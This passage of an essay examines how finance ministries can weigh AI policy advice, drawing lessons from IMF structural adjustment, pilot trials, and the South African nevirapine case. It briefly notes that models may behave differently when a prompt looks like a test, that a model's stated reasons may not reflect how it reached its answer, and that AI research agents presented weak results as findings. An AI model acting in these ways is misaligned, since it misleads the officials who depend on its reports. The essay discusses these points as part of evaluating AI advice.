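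The government could instead try the reform in a tenth of the country and extend it only if it works. The country would still gain $10 billion if the reform works, but would lose $2 billion rather than $20 billion if it fails. This plan is worth $6.4 billion on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2), before the cost of delay. To do as well without a trial, the government would need a reform with an 88 percent chance of working.

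Trials can also give the wrong result. If the pilot does so one time in five, the plan is still worth about $4.1 billion. If the pilot is no better than a coin toss, the plan is worth about $0.6 billion, less than adopting the reform everywhere at once.

A pilot might mislead because the government ran it in the districts with the best managers, or because some effects, such as falling crop prices, appear only at full scale. AI tools can also do well in tests and badly in use. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

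Trials are worth less when the advice is more reliable. In this example, the trial adds $5.4 billion when the reform has a 30 percent chance of failing, but only $0.9 billion when that chance is 5 percent. A government with a very reliable adviser would be right to skip the trial if waiting cost more than that.

### When a trial is not possible

Greece could not have spent a year testing budget cuts on Crete in 2010, because it had already lost access to private lenders. A crisis also makes an adviser's record less useful. The combination formula assumes that errors stay about the same size over time, but the multiplier that had worked before 2008 was wrong in 2010. An AI system's excellent record on ordinary budgets therefore does not justify the same trust in a financial crisis. The government may have to act on its best guess, but it can favor reversible measures and set a date to reconsider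 them.

Some policies, like the British probation reform, take too long to show results. A government can use an early measure instead, such as how many children enroll in school rather than how much they learn. But the early measure may improve while the final one does not.

Other policies cannot be tested properly through a partial or temporary trial. A country cannot devalue its currency in one province. It can cut a tariff temporarily, but firms may not invest in new export factories if they expect the tariff to return, so the trial could fail even if a permanent cut would succeed. For these policies, a government has to rely more on other countries' experience, which is subject to selection bias.

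### How AI advice differs from the IMF's

An AI system has no loan to withhold, so a minister who finds its case for devaluation unconvincing can ignore it. This should make governments less likely to adopt policies they do not believe in, a problem the lenders hoped to solve with ownership. The closest precedent is the IMF's program without a loan, for which the evidence was encouraging but weak. However, AI advice comes without money, which Kuruc's results suggest was the most useful part of an IMF rescue.

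AI advice is also much easier to question. An IMF mission came a few times a year, while an official can have an AI system redo an analysis with multipliers of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in one morning. If the recommendation changes, the ministry knows to investigate the multiplier, and if it doesn't, the ministry can worry less about it. But an official who wants a particular answer can also keep asking until it appears. If each run has a 10 percent chance of supporting a pet project, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of ten runs will.

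AI systems may also become better economists than anyone a ministry could hire. If an AI typically missed growth by 1 point and the ministry by 3, the AI would deserve a weight of 0.9 even if their errors were unrelated. Rejecting its forecasts because the IMF was often wrong would be a serious mistake. But the AI's advantage would show quickly. After ten forecasts, the ministry would have only about a one in a thousand chance of looking more accurate. Checking a very capable adviser's record before relying on it would therefore cause only a short delay, at least on questions with an early answer.

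AI advice is harder to trust in other ways. Polak's model had four equations, so critics could work out which assumption had failed. A language model's answer comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read in this way, and the reasons included in the answer may not be what produced it. A ministry can avoid part of this problem by asking for a spreadsheet or a short program instead of an opinion, because officials can then read and change the assumptions.

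The companies that make AI systems have their own interests, for instance in energy prices, taxes and how strictly governments regulate AI. The IMF's largest shareholders had interests too, but the IMF eventually set up an evaluator that could publish embarrassing findings about it. Outsiders have less access to AI companies, and even privileged access can be limited. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered.

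That commercial motive is reasonable and does not suggest that Anthropic slants its models' policy advice. But a finance ministry will usually see less than METR did, so it would struggle to detect a slant in any company's model.

A model may also behave differently when its instructions look like a test, so a ministry that gives it fifty old budget questions in a row may learn little about how it answers officials in their everyday work. The best protection is to score the answers it gives in that work.

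### Checkable and open-ended questions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks. Developers can train models on millions of coding problems with clear answers because software can check whether a program passes its tests. No similar test exists for whether Zambia should sell its mines, and that kind of training is harder for most economic reforms because their success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

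Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide part of the evidence in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use for each agent and computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' work as if it were a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both results, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

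The IMF's evaluators would recognize the agents' mistakes. The agents tested ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and carrying on. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that.

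Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions, so their standard was demanding. But lack of time or money does not seem to explain the result, since both agents finished early with more than half of their model budget unspent. The main tests used Claude Opus 4.8. Repeating one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

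More recent tests by METR are consistent with this. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues included tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while their performance on some other tasks kept improving exponentially.

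None of these studies tested economic advice, and the gap could close. But for now, a model's success in mathematics or programming is weak evidence that it can judge whether a reform suits a country. How much weight its advice deserves depends on how soon and how well someone can check it.

| Question for the AI | How a ministry can check the answer | How much weight to give it |
|---|---|---|
| Do the debt projections add up? | Redo the arithmetic | Accept it once it checks out |
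| What will tax receipts be next month? | Compare the forecast with the result | Use the combination formula |
| How much will a budget cut reduce output? | Compare results over several years, while conditions may change | Plan for a range of answers |
| Should the country privatize its railways? | Try it in part or study other countries, with no certain answer | Treat it as an argument to examine |

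### When ignoring experts was costly

Structural adjustment is weak evidence of how often experts are wrong, because it is a single disappointing episode and a convenient example for anyone who distrusts them. In other episodes, governments did far more harm by rejecting expert advice.

In August 2003, leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano suspended polio vaccination over rumors that the vaccine caused infertility. They resumed it eleven months later, but the virus spread from northern Nigeria to about twenty countries that had been free of polio.

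In South Africa, President Thabo Mbeki publicly questioned whether HIV causes AIDS, and his government was slow to provide the drugs that treat it. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005. They compared the number of people treated with the number the government could feasibly have treated. Like the studies of IMF programs, the estimate depends on a counterfactual, but even a third of it would be 110,000 deaths.

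The medical advice had much better evidence behind it than structural adjustment did. In 1999 researchers in Uganda reported that a single dose of the drug nevirapine for the mother and one for her newborn cut HIV transmission by nearly half, compared with an older drug. Within about four months, they could tell whether a baby had been infected. Doctors could repeat such trials in other countries, and nobody had to argue about what counted as success. Economists evaluating an adjustment program had no randomly chosen comparison group, waited years for results, and disagreed about whether to judge a program by growth, inflation or poverty.

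These differences matter within medicine too. For years, many doctors prescribed hormones after menopause partly to protect women's hearts. They relied mostly on observational studies, in which women who took hormones had less heart disease. In 2002 a large randomized trial found that a common hormone combination raised the risk. The earlier studies had suffered from selection bias, since the women who chose to take hormones were healthier to begin with. By contrast, the profession had tested nevirapine in trials, and it was right about that drug.

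A consensus can be sound without fast feedback, repeated trials or measurable outcomes. Climate science rests on physics that researchers have tested many times in other ways, even though nobody can run a trial on the world's climate. A minister should therefore ask how experts have tested the parts of their argument, even if nobody can test the whole of it. The financing gap formula would have failed this test, because its two main claims were easy to check against data and wrong for most countries.

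A poor record among experts does not mean a minister's own judgment is better. Suppose the experts are right on yes-or-no questions 80 percent of the time, the minister is right 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the experts are right about 73 percent of the time. A minister who overrules them needs a specific reason, such as local knowledge the experts lack.

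The South African case also shows how two common remedies for bad advice, seeking dissent and running pilots, can go wrong. Mbeki invited scientists who denied that HIV causes AIDS onto an advisory panel. The government also ran a pilot that limited nevirapine in public hospitals mainly to 18 sites. When the evidence is already as strong as it was for nevirapine, a pilot adds almost nothing and people die because of the delay.

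### Practices for governments

The failures of structural adjustment suggest several precautions, most of which take little effort. One is to record every important AI forecast before the outcome is known, along with the model version, the question and all the runs, including those officials did not use. The World Bank's 1992 claim that its loans had raised growth by up to four points shows why an adviser should not be the only one to evaluate its advice. Recording forecasts both with and without the policy also lets officials check whether the errors grow with the size of the policy, which is how Blanchard and Leigh found the mistake about budget cuts.

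To avoid hidden assumptions like the forecasters' multiplier in 2010, a ministry can require every AI recommendation to list the few assumptions that matter most and the point at which each would change the advice. For example, a memo might recommend early budget cuts only if the multiplier is below 0.9 and the central bank can still lower interest rates. *Recalibrating assumptions on AI* (Holland Michel, 2023) similarly recommends that governments identify policy assumptions that lack firm evidence, consider the counterarguments and ask whose interests the assumptions serve. The paper is about policies on AI, but its advice applies equally to policies that AI helps to write. Assumptions also need a review date. One of the paper's own counterpoints, that AI had imitated only narrow facets of human intelligence in narrow tasks, is already out of date.

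Rajan's warning about banks had no effect because nobody at the IMF had to respond to it. A ministry can assign someone to argue against each major recommendation, with help from an AI system that has not seen the original analysis. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested got plenty of good criticism and made poor use of it, so someone other than the recommendation's author should decide whether the author's reply is adequate. The critic should also have to state what evidence would settle the matter. That requirement would have helped in South Africa, where the claim that HIV was harmless had already failed the obvious tests. A language model can write a persuasive case against almost anything, so good writing should not count in the critic's favor.

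Many IMF programs stopped partway and never resumed. Staged adoption would have limited the damage if each stage had been useful by itself. A government reforming fuel subsidies, for instance, would leave poor households worse off if it raised prices and then stopped. If it set up cash payments to those households first, they would be better off even if the reform went no further.

The government also needs to set a stop condition for each stage in advance, so that it does not keep pursuing outdated targets as Greece did. A ministry might agree to pause if growth falls a certain amount below the forecast. If the forecast typically misses by 2 points, growth will be at least 2 points too low by chance about 16 percent of the time, and at least 4 points too low about 2 percent of the time. A strict limit would therefore interrupt many good policies, while a loose one would let bad policies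 run longer. The plan should also say what happens after a pause, since abandoning a reform halfway can be worse than finishing it.

Finally, people harmed by a policy need a way to be heard that does not depend on the ministry that designed the policy. Under structural adjustment, hospitals' complaints did depend on that ministry. A government could publish the results of its household surveys and let an independent body force a review if the results are bad enough. The power to force a review matters more than the surveys. South Africa's Treatment Action Campaign, an activist group whose members included many people with HIV, had protested for years before it took the government to court over nevirapine. In 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to lift its restrictions on the drug.
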